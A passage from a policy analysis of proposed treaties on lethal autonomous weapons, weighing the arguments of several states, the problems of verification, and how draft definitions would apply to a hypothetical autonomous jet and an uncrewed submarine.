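Supporters also argue that time is short. States banned blinding lasers before armies depended on them, which made the ban easy to accept. An air force that has bought 500 drones with an autonomous attack mode will be much less willing to give up that mode. India replied that the technology is still changing quickly and that rules should not stigmatise it. The group's definition partly meets this concern because it describes what a weapon can do, regardless of the technology it uses.

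Russia opposed new limits on humanitarian grounds, arguing that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm that war does. The argument has some merit, since a machine does not fire out of fear or revenge and can wait for a clearer view when a soldier might not dare to. But a two-tier treaty would leave such weapons legal, because the makers of a weapon that reliably spares civilians should be able to show that its effects are predictable.

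The hardest objection for European governments is that Russia would not join a treaty. Singapore said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. If jamming cut its radio link, a Belgian unit bound by the treaty might have to hold its fire while the Russian unit opposite would not. The threat from Russia has already led several European countries to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in recent years.

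Treaty supporters can reply that states already accept limits when fighting enemies who break the rules, and that the ban on mines made them harder to buy and to justify, even for countries outside the treaty. This reply is convincing for weapons that behave unpredictably, because they also endanger the side that uses them. It is much less convincing for a weapon that attacks only tanks at the front, because a state that gave it up might lose ground and save few civilians. The joint appeal that the UN and the Red Cross renewed in August 2026 does not ask for a blanket ban (Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026)), so it is compatible with treating these two kinds of weapon differently.

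Checking compliance would be difficult. An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a pilot's approval. Records of each attack would help after an incident, but the group dropped the reference to traceability that might have led to a duty to keep such records.

A treaty outside the convention would avoid the Russian veto but could divide allies. The cluster munitions treaty handles this by letting members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons, as long as the members do not use them themselves. This rule works because a cluster bomb plainly belongs to one air force. The rule would be harder to apply to a British submarine with an American torpedo under an Australian officer's direction.

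### The aircraft and the submarine

An uncrewed jet that physically cannot fire unless a pilot approves each shot falls outside the September definition and would not have to change.

Now suppose the same jet has a second mode, for heavy jamming, in which it attacks any aircraft that matches a stored description. Because the jet can then attack by itself, it is a lethal autonomous weapon under the chair's interpretation, even if the air force never uses the second mode. That does not make it illegal. The pilot's approval clearly involves human judgment. But the Red Cross complained that the report lacks specific operational guidance, so the text is unlikely to settle whether seven seconds per shot is enough. The air force would have to be able to understand the effects of the autonomous mode too, or remove that mode. The chair's interpretation does not settle whether a jet is "capable" of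 something it could do only after a software update.

An undersea vehicle permitted to attack one class of minelayer in a set area without further approval clearly meets the definition, because its commander has chosen the category of target and the vehicle identifies which ships belong to it. Turkey understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. If other states read it that way, the vehicle could remain in use.

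The vehicle's operators might still have to narrow its orders. In the earlier example of a 48-hour patrol, most of the vessels the vehicle identified as targets would be merchant ships. A commander who knew this could hardly launch it lawfully, and one who did not would not meet the requirement to understand its effects. Narrower orders could solve the problem without changing the vehicle.

The provisions that the group dropped would also have required a person's approval before the vehicle followed a ship out of its area or moved on to another class of target. The vehicle would have had to record the sounds on which it based each attack, in a form that investigators could recover even if it sank.

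A treaty like the one the Red Cross wants would require the biggest changes to the submarine, because a vehicle that cannot receive its commander's orders fails the requirement that someone be able to switch it off in time. The submarine would need a reliable way to receive a stop order, which might mean giving up much of the silence that makes it useful. Giving it an authority that expired unless regularly renewed might not be enough. The jet could comply by losing its jamming mode.
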